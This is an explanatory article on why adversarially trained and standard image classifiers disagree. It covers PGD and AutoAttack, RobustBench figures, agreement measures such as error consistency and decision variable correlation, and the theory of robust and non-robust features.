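# Why adversarially trained and standard image classifiers give different answers to the same image

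## Two ways to train the same classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the coefficients in these operations, called weights, until the network labels a large set of example photographs correctly. More than a decade ago, researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network give the wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, alters each training photograph to mislead the network, then corrects the network on the altered version.

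Adversarial training changes how a network classifies tampered images, as intended. It also changes the labels the network gives to many unaltered photographs, and researchers only partly understand why. A *standard network* is a classifier trained only on unaltered images. A *robust network* is one trained on adversarially perturbed images, and it is robust only in the ways, and to the degree, that researchers have measured.

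### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, one of which is cats. A cat photograph from it has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Software usually rescales these numbers from the range 0–255 to 0–1.

The network passes these numbers through its layers. The last layer before the class scores produces a shorter list of activations, called the network's *representation* of the image. In the common architecture WideResNet-28-10, this list has 640 activations. The *classification layer* computes each class's score by taking a weighted sum of the activations and adding a constant. In symbols, z = Wh + b, where h is the representation and z holds the ten scores, or *logits*.

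Suppose the cat logit is 5, the dog logit is 3 and the other eight are 0. The softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), converts them into probabilities of about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 0.6% for each of the rest. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to close the two-point gap between the cat and dog logits by changing only the pixels.

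### The two objectives

Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(y), where y is the correct class. It is close to zero when the network gives the right class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training photographs x:

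minimise over θ: average of L(f(x; θ), y)

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here δ is a perturbation, one small number for each pixel value, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attack may make. The label y stays the same, so the network must classify the photograph and every picture within ε of it as "cat", and training penalises the worst error among them. When ε is zero, the second objective is the same as the first. Both methods can use the same architecture, photographs and labels.

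The meaning of "within ε" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attack move all 3,072 values at once, each up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds this budget. The ℓ2 budget does allow a change of 0.5, half the brightness range, to one value if the others stay fixed, but the ℓ∞ budget forbids it. Because each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, a network trained against one is not guaranteed to withstand the other.

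### Finding the worst perturbation

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the photograph itself, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 values the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss, and how steeply.
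3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, then hand the resulting image to the training procedure, which updates the weights on it.

The gradient depends on the network's current weights, so the procedure has to compute new perturbations as the weights change. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four robust networks trained with three such steps, which takes roughly four times the computation of standard training per image. Tests of finished networks can use more steps, and *Auto-ART* (2026) uses 100 steps of 2/255. Four steps of that size can move a pixel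 value from the centre to the edge of the perturbation budget, and the rest are used to search for a better combination of changes.

Two variants recur in the literature. TRADES, from 2019, keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty, weighted by a coefficient, for any difference between the network's probabilities on the clean and perturbed versions. Single-step training replaces the loop with one large gradient step, which takes much less computation but can become unstable when the perturbation budget is large. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports this instability in small networks for handwritten digits, where accuracy on unaltered images became unstable under only one of three adversarial training schemes, the one built on the sign of the gradient.

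### Measuring robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* would ideally be the share for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that nobody can search the whole neighbourhood of an image, so in practice the figure is the share that survives the strongest attacks tried. Better attacks can lower this figure but not raise it, so every published robust accuracy of this kind is an upper estimate.

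The overestimate can be large. PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When a network's logits are very far apart, the probability of the right class is so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and the network appears robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) divided the logits of such a CIFAR-10 network by a constant. The predicted labels stayed the same because the order of the logits did not change, but PGD began to work and the measured robustness dropped.

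Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting at twice the perturbation budget and halving the step when progress stalls. One of these maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for a small perturbation that moves the image across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points.

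Tests with the same ε can also differ in difficulty. Ismalej and colleagues attacked standard digit networks in two ways, using the same nominal ε. Moving every pixel by the full ε lowered accuracy by 23 points, while scaling the gradient so that only its largest entry reached ε lowered it by 5.5. Both perturbations respect the same ℓ∞ limit, but the second leaves most of the allowed change unused.

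Researchers compare robustness figures on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It scores networks with AutoAttack and records a lower figure whenever someone finds a stronger attack. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often make a network harder to attack without making it more robust. MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that are already robust, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but lost first place when a later attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

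All of this concerns small, bounded changes. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. A standard network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three robust networks each labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

We first compare a standard and a robust network of the same architecture on RobustBench, alongside the current top-ranked model. The ℓ∞ perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes.

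| Data set | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (leader) | adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | standard | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (leader) | adversarial | 78.62% | 59.68% |

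The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. It may not be the strongest model overall, because RobustBench's model tables omit larger training runs such as the one in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

On CIFAR-10, the robust network in the matched pair is only about two points less accurate on clean images, but it trained on 20 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. The leader trained on 300 million. A robust WideResNet-34-10 on the same list, trained without synthetic images, reaches 85.31% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the leader beats the standard ResNet-50 even on clean images, but this is due more to its architecture than to adversarial training, since it uses Swin-L, a newer design with nearly 200 million weights. When both networks are ResNet-50s, the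 robust one is 12.5 points less accurate on clean images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust networks that RobustBench listed, the newest from 2024, with standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the weaker ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The gap to the best standard networks of any design, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, is larger still. About half of the matches are approximate because nobody had published a standard score for the exact architecture, though all 30 on ImageNet are exact. The standard scores also come from other people's training recipes, so the averages do not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training.

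Training one architecture both ways gives a closer comparison. For three sizes of XCiT, a type of vision transformer, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports clean accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% on ImageNet with standard training. Their robust counterparts on RobustBench score eight to nine points lower. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 90.0% when trained on unaltered images, and 86.1%, 78.7% and 71.3% when trained adversarially at three increasing perturbation budgets. The drop probably has to do with which image features each kind of training rewards.

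### Same data, same labels, different answers

The accuracy gap between the two ResNet-50s in the table means that they disagree on some images, but it doesn't determine how many. Given their clean accuracies, they must label at least 12.5% of the test images differently, and the figure would be 59.5% if they never erred on the same image. Even two networks with identical accuracy could be wrong about entirely different photographs. Explaining why a standard and a robust network disagree, despite having the same training photographs, architecture and list of labels, therefore takes more than explaining why one scores lower. The explanation can also differ across three kinds of input.

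Ordinary, unaltered images are the simplest case. When the two classifiers disagree on one, the disagreement comes from differences in their weights, which result from the two training procedures and the randomness in each run.

On attacked images, disagreement between the networks depends on whose gradients the attacker used. A perturbation fitted to the standard network will nearly always change that network's label but often leave the robust network's label unchanged, so the two are almost certain to disagree. Robust accuracies do not measure this disagreement, because AutoAttack builds a separate set of perturbed images for each network. The 0% and 67.31% in the table were therefore measured on different images.

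Researchers can also synthesise images that two networks classify differently. Reznik and colleagues adjusted the input to an image generator until one network gave a high probability to one class, such as "lion", and another network gave a high probability to a different class, such as "race car". They collected 1,008 of these *controversial stimuli*. They compared only robust networks with each other, though earlier work on smaller images had also compared standard networks with robust ones. Because these images are selected to cause disagreement, they can reveal differences that don't appear on test photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how often two networks disagree on photographs.

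## How agreement between two classifiers is measured

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same test images and count how often their labels match. This count is hard to interpret when one classifier is more accurate, and standard networks are usually more accurate than adversarially trained ones. More detailed measures compare which images each network gets wrong, the probabilities each assigns to the labels, or the activations inside the networks.

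Suppose that a standard network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and a robust network 750, and that their results overlap like this:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 730 | 220 | 950 |
| Standard network wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that on 18 of the 30 images that both get wrong, they give the same wrong label.

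### Agreement rate

The *agreement rate* is the share of inputs to which two networks give the same label:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ zᵢⱼ = argmaxⱼ z′ᵢⱼ]

Here zᵢⱼ and z′ᵢⱼ are the two networks' logits for class j on image i. The bracket equals 1 when both networks rank the same class first, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the networks agree on the 730 images they both classify correctly and on the 18 to which they give the same wrong label, so the agreement rate is 74.8%.

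The accuracy gap forces some disagreement, as it did for the two ResNet-50s. The agreement rate cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, so the maximum here is 80%. The minimum is 70%, which occurs if the networks never err on the same image. The gap makes 200 of the 252 disagreements in the example unavoidable.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the two classifiers' accuracies, which limit how much they can agree. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* compares networks only with others trained at the same perturbation budget, and finds that the more robust ones agree with each other less. Robust networks also differ more from each other in accuracy, so the paper plots the observed agreement against the limits set by accuracy. The observed agreement was not close to the upper limit, so the accuracy gaps did not force the decline.

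### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that takes accuracy into account. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between human raters, and called the result *error consistency*. It uses only whether each network was right or wrong on each image:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

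The observed overlap c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap c_exp is the overlap the two networks would have, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means the networks fail on exactly the same images, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

In the example, c_obs is 76%, slightly more than the agreement rate, because the 12 images with two different wrong labels now count as overlap. Independent errors would give 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%, so κ is (0.76 − 0.725) / 0.275, or about 0.13.

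The networks' κ of 0.13 is nearly half the maximum possible, although it looks close to independence. The observed overlap could not have exceeded 80%, which limits κ to 0.075 / 0.275, or about 0.27. κ would have reached that limit only if the robust network had failed on every image that the standard network got wrong. As Geirhos and colleagues note in their appendix, κ corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it.

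The ceiling depends on the two accuracies themselves as well as the gap between them. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a limit from the gap d alone, κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). For a 20-point gap this limit is 0.62, which two networks can reach only if their accuracies are 60% and 40%. The same gap lowers the ceiling much further when accuracy is nearly perfect. The last three rows below apply the full formula to clean accuracies listed on RobustBench.

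| Pair | Accuracies | Highest possible agreement | Overlap if errors are independent | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% and 75% | 80% | 72.5% | 0.27 |
| Same gap, lower accuracies | 60% and 40% | 80% | 48% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, standard and robust WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% and 92.44% | 97.7% | 88.0% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, standard WideResNet-28-10 and robust WideResNet-34-10 without synthetic images | 94.78% and 85.31% | 90.5% | 81.6% | 0.48 |
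| ImageNet, standard and robust ResNet-50 | 76.52% and 64.02% | 87.5% | 57.4% | 0.71 |

κ is zero when one classifier makes no errors and the other makes some. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove this and also interpret κ using a model in which one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and is otherwise independent. κ equals the share copied if the two accuracies are equal; otherwise, it is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on which classifier copies the other. In the worked example, κ would be 0.13 if the robust network copied 37% of the standard network's results, or if the standard network copied 9% of the robust network's. The factor is 1 when the classifier being copied is right exactly half the time, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test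 images on which the reference classifier has that accuracy.

κ is a noisy statistic. The bootstrap estimates this noise by repeatedly drawing as many images as there are in the test set, with replacement, and recomputing κ each time to see how much it varies. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. This matters most for experiments with human observers, who can label only a few hundred images. The interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images, so on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 it would be about a fifth as wide. However, a bootstrap over images does not show how much κ would change if the two networks were retrained.

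### The same wrong label

κ makes no distinction between two networks that both call a cat a dog and two that call it a dog and a frog. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, fill this gap with an *error disagreement ratio*. They take the images that both networks get wrong, and divide the number with different wrong labels by the number with the same one. In the example this is 12/18, or 0.67. If the ratio is r, the share of joint errors with the same wrong label is 1/(1 + r), here 60%.

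This share has no obvious baseline. Two networks that picked their wrong labels at random from the nine other classes of CIFAR-10 would match on one joint error in nine. But a cat is much easier to mistake for a dog than for a ship, so even networks with little else in common would match more often than that. The share also excludes images that only one network gets wrong, which account for 240 of the 252 disagreements in the example.

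### Probabilities and rankings

Labels hide how close a decision was. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the full sets of class probabilities, P from one network and Q from the other:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ M) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/mⱼ), which grows as P moves away from M. Averaging over the test images gives one number for the pair of networks. This number is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities for every image, and at most log 2 (about 0.69) with natural logarithms.

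The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two networks' predicted probabilities can be higher on an image they label the same way than on one they label differently. For example, if the standard network gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and the robust network gives 60% and 40%, both label the image "cat", but the divergence is 0.063 nats because their confidence differs. On another image, the standard network might give 55% to "cat" and 45% to "dog", and the robust network the reverse. The labels then differ, but the divergence is only 0.005 nats because both networks are almost evenly split between the two classes.

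Divergence can also mislead because it is sensitive to differences in confidence. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the classes. Adversarial training has a somewhat similar effect. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that robust networks tend to have lower top logits than standard ones. A large divergence between a standard and a robust network may therefore come from the robust network's lower confidence, not from a difference in how they classify the image.

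Rankings avoid this problem. *Top-k overlap* takes the k classes that each network considers most likely for an image and computes the share they have in common:

overlapₖ = |Tₖ ∩ T′ₖ| / k

If one network's first three classes are cat, dog and frog, and the other's are cat, deer and dog, the share of their top k classes that they have in common is 1 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and two thirds for k = 3. Chance alone gives an overlap of k divided by the number of classes, which is 0.3 for the top three of ten classes. The measure does not depend on the order within the top k, or on whether the second class had a probability of 40% or 0.4%.

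Ranking test images by confidence shows whether two networks are confident about the same ones. Each network's images are sorted by the probability of the predicted label. If an image is in position r for one network and r′ for the other, its *rank difference* is |r − r′| / N, where N is the number of images. For example, an image ranked 100th for the standard network and 700th for the robust one, out of 1,000, has a rank difference of 0.6. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference would be about one third. An overall drop in confidence doesn't affect the result if the order of the images stays the same. Two networks could be equally confident about every image and still give each one a different label, so the rank difference is useful only together with a measure of label agreement.

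### Decision variable correlation

All of these measures use a network's output. Qian and colleagues instead use the representation one layer before the output, and measure how strongly it favours one class over another. Their *decision variable correlation* comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that models a yes-or-no choice as a comparison between a continuous quantity and a cut-off. For two networks and two classes, such as cats and dogs, it is calculated as follows.

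1. Collect each network's representations of the cat and dog images, and reduce them to 25 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
2. For each network, use linear discriminant analysis to find the axis that best separates cats from dogs.
3. Project every image onto that axis. The resulting number, the decision variable, is high for a clear cat, low for a clear dog and intermediate for an ambiguous picture.
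4. Correlate the two networks' decision variables across the cat images alone, and then across the dog images alone.
5. Repeat for every pair of classes and average all the correlations.

Step 4 matters because any two competent networks separate cats from dogs, which alone would produce a high correlation if the calculation included both classes. Within one class, the correlation is high only if both networks score the same cats as typical and the same cats as doglike. To correct for noise, Qian and colleagues split each network's activations into two halves and divide the correlation between the networks by the correlation between the halves of the same network.

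The method was tested on 3,200 pictures of objects from eight classes, set against natural backgrounds. Recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques already existed for these pictures, and the correlation between the two animals was 0.57. Nine robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another and substantially lower correlations with standard ImageNet networks. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of network, and it indicates that they differ in which images they treat as typical of a class, as well as in accuracy. It is less clear that adversarial training itself makes robust networks alike, since the nine had similar training procedures.

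The method replaces each network's own classification layer with a newly fitted axis. This makes it insensitive to a network's bias toward one class, but also removes one possible source of disagreement. Two networks with a correlation near 1 can still give different labels if their classification layers have different decision boundaries.

### The dispute over κ

Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard networks are remarkably consistent with one another, more so than people are. They tested sixteen ImageNet-trained networks on three sets of unusual images, including 160 line drawings. The highest κ was 0.793, between a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18, which have quite different architectures. Qian and colleagues, using decision variable correlation, found that standard networks were only about as similar to each other as the two monkeys were.

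Geirhos and colleagues attribute the high κ values to biases in the networks' decisions. The experiment used sixteen broad categories, such as "dog" and "car", but the networks had learned a thousand narrow ones. To get a probability for each broad category, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the narrow classes within it. On line drawings, this procedure led the networks to choose some categories far too often, which raised κ. In the extreme case, if two networks answered "bird" to every drawing, both would be right on the birds and wrong on everything else, so κ would be 1 even though neither had recognised anything.

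Qian and colleagues then replaced the averaging with a logistic regression fitted to the networks' activations, after which the κ values mostly agreed with their own measure, decision variable correlation. On the 3,200 object pictures, with the same kind of decoder, κ averaged 0.23 between networks and was 0.22 between the monkeys. They also simulated two observers with a growing shared preference for one category, and κ changed strongly while decision variable correlation stayed the same.

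The criticism of the line-drawing result is convincing, but κ is still the right measure for some purposes. It counts the biases two networks share, which is necessary for predicting whether they will fail on the same photographs, because shared biases cause real shared failures. Those biases have to be excluded when testing whether the networks extract the same evidence from a picture. It would be useful to have both κ and decision variable correlation for a standard and a robust network on the same images. A low κ with a high decision variable correlation would suggest different cut-offs between classes, while low values on both would suggest different evidence.

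### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training starts from random weights and goes through the photographs in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and networks trained with different seeds make somewhat different errors. Some of the disagreement between a standard and a robust network would therefore exist even if adversarial training did not affect how networks classify unaltered images.

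Wald and colleagues measured this background level for standard ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, as the baseline for a method of training more varied networks. The networks differed only in their seed, and each was nearly 95% accurate. Their κ was about 0.52, their Jensen-Shannon divergence about 2.7% and their error disagreement ratio about 0.31. The last figure means that when two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label roughly three quarters of the time. These figures imply that two such networks give different labels to between 5% and 6% of the test images, about the same share as each gets wrong.

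If a standard and a robust network disagree on 8% of CIFAR-10 images, most of that disagreement could be ordinary variation between training runs. To attribute disagreement to adversarial training, researchers must show that these mixed pairs disagree more than pairs of standard networks trained with different seeds, and also more than pairs of robust networks trained with different seeds. The second comparison is necessary because adversarial training may vary more from run to run than standard training does.

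Because their accuracies differ, the standard WideResNet-28-10 and the robust WideResNet-34-10 in the table above cannot have a κ higher than 0.48, even if the robust network repeats every error of the standard one. Two standard networks with different seeds have a κ of 0.52. A κ below this seed-to-seed baseline is therefore evidence of a different way of classifying only if the accuracies are close. One could instead compare the robust network with a standard network of similar accuracy, for example one whose training stopped early.

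### Images that hide the differences

Many test images are no use for telling networks apart. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time, such as the seed, the order of the photographs, the optimiser or the batch size. In one condition they used a DenseNet-121 instead. On the 50,000 validation images, κ between each variant and the original network was around 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture reduced agreement no more than changing the seed did, or than random rounding effects in the graphics processor.

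The mix of easy and hard images explained this. Across thirteen of these standard networks, 48.2% of the photographs were *trivial* (every network got them right) and 14.3% were *impossible* (every network got them wrong). On the remaining 37.5%, some networks were right and others wrong. If the networks had been independent and all images equally hard, almost no photographs would have been trivial or impossible.

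Meding and colleagues repeated the analysis with eleven networks chosen to be as different as possible. The networks included a vision transformer, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1. When one network was allowed to be an exception on each image, 46.0% of the images were trivial, 11.5% were impossible, and 42.5% were in between. When they removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero.

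The worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 600 of the 730 images that both networks get right are trivial, and 20 of the 30 that both get wrong are impossible. Removing these leaves 380 images, of which both networks are right on 130 and both are wrong on 10. Their overlap drops from 76% to 37%, and κ falls from 0.13 to −0.07. The networks have not changed, but their errors now seem to coincide slightly less often than chance would predict, rather than more often.

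Meding and colleagues argue that the fall in κ is not a trivial result of the selection, because two networks could still have agreed on the remaining images. That is true, but removing images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, always lowers κ unless it is already 1, so only the size of the fall is informative. Comparing κ values across studies that selected their images differently is also risky. A fairer comparison would choose the in-between images with one group of networks and measure κ on another group.

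Mislabelled images do not explain the in-between group, because human raters disagreed about the label on about 9% of these images, nearly the same share as in the whole validation set. Nine observers who saw pairs of one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that was harder for a network 81% of the time. In a second experiment, networks averaged 34% accuracy on images with a very odd presentation, such as an unusual viewpoint, and 61% on images with a normal one.

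Published κ values between standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks are scarce. The eleven-network experiment was suited to producing them, but Meding and colleagues discuss the networks as a group, not the robust ResNet-50 on its own. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* lists accuracies of 75.8% for a standard ResNet-50 and, for robust versions, 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 62.8% at a budget of 3. These accuracies cap κ between the standard network and the robust ones at 0.86 and 0.70. At the smaller budget, the accuracy gap alone could not explain a κ well below the 0.7 that standard networks reach with each other. At the larger budget, the cap is itself about 0.7.

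## The image features each network relies on

Standard and adversarially trained networks can learn from the same photographs and still base their labels on different features. On the most widely accepted account, photographs contain many faint patterns that each carry a little information about the label, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Standard training uses these patterns because together they predict the label very well, while adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on them because an attacker can reverse them all at once to cause a wrong label.

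The idea comes from two papers by overlapping groups at MIT. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) formulated it mathematically in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested it on photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still uses the same model in its theorem on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

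### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an "image" is a list of d + 1 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} drawn independently from N(ηy, 1)

N(ηy, 1) is the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. x₁ is a strong feature, which usually equals the label. The other d numbers are weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label.

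With p = 0.95, d = 400 and η = 0.15, a classifier that outputs the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right with probability Φ(0.15), about 56%, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The average of all 400 weak features has mean 0.15y and standard deviation 1/√400 = 0.05. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations to the correct side of zero, and its sign is right with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%.

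Training that rewards only clean accuracy will therefore favour the average. The best classifier weights all 401 features by how informative they are and reaches 99.95% accuracy, so the strong feature adds almost no accuracy.

An attacker who can change every number by up to 2η = 0.30 can subtract 0.30y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.15y to −0.15y, which gives it exactly the distribution of the opposite class. The shift is less than a third of each feature's standard deviation. The attacker can also shrink the strong feature from 1 to 0.7 but can't change its sign.

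| Input | Averaging classifier right | Strong-feature classifier right | Different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.87% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Weak features shifted by 0.30 against the label | 0.13% | 95% | 94.9% |

With only two labels, the classifiers disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. On clean inputs, they disagree with probability 0.99865 × 0.05 + 0.00135 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. The averaging classifier is right in 97.5% of these disagreements.

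The error consistency κ between these two classifiers is exactly zero because the noise in the strong feature is independent of the noise in the weak ones. Real networks tend to have a higher κ, since some photographs are hard for every network. The model contains no such inputs, so it explains why two classifiers might give different answers but not which photographs are hard for both.

### Why the model allows no compromise

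Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier, including a neural network, with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. The proof assumes unlimited data and uses only the attack described above.

1. Let α be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and β its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall clean error is pα + (1 − p)β, which is at most δ.
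2. The attack gives the weak features the distribution of class −y. If the strong feature still equals y, the input looks like a clean member of class −y with a wrong strong feature. The classifier outputs y on such inputs only when it makes an error, which has probability β.
3. If the strong feature equals −y, the input looks like an ordinary member of class −y, and the classifier outputs y with probability α.
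4. Accuracy under the attack is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α. Because p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

When p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The strong-feature classifier has 95% clean and robust accuracy, exactly meeting the bound.

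### What adversarial training does with weak features

A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the features, shows why adversarial training drops the weak ones. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the classifier's margin, the amount by which the sum favours the correct label, by ε times the total size of the weights. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the margin on average, and the perturbation subtracts ε. When ε is larger than η, the weight lowers the margin overall, so training removes it. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 2p − 1 = 0.9 and the perturbation subtracts 0.30, so training keeps it.

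Tsipras and colleagues prove this for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, with slightly more informative weak features (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.2 when d is 400). Standard training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while with adversarial training both accuracies are p.

The outcome depends on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.05, the averaging classifier in the worked example is still right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, which is better than the strong feature. Its accuracy falls below 95% only when the budget exceeds about 0.07. A robust classifier should therefore rely on fewer features as its training budget grows.

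Ilyas and colleagues derive a gradual version of the same effect for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, under an ℓ2 attacker. The standard classifier weights each direction by the distance between the class means divided by the variance, so it relies heavily on directions with little noise. Adversarial training leaves the means alone and replaces each variance s with a larger one:

s_robust = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

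The constant 1/λ grows with the budget. Suppose two directions have equal differences between the means, but variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard classifier gives the lower-variance direction 100 times the weight of the other. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, so the robust classifier still favors that direction, but by a factor of only about 9. This change in weights rotates the decision boundary, and the two classifiers disagree about inputs that fall between the old boundary and the new one.

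This gradual version fits the stepwise loss of clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s mentioned earlier. Mixing unaltered images into the training recovers part of the loss but makes the network less robust. Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and leaving half of each training batch unaltered raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. On small training sets of handwritten digits, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew.

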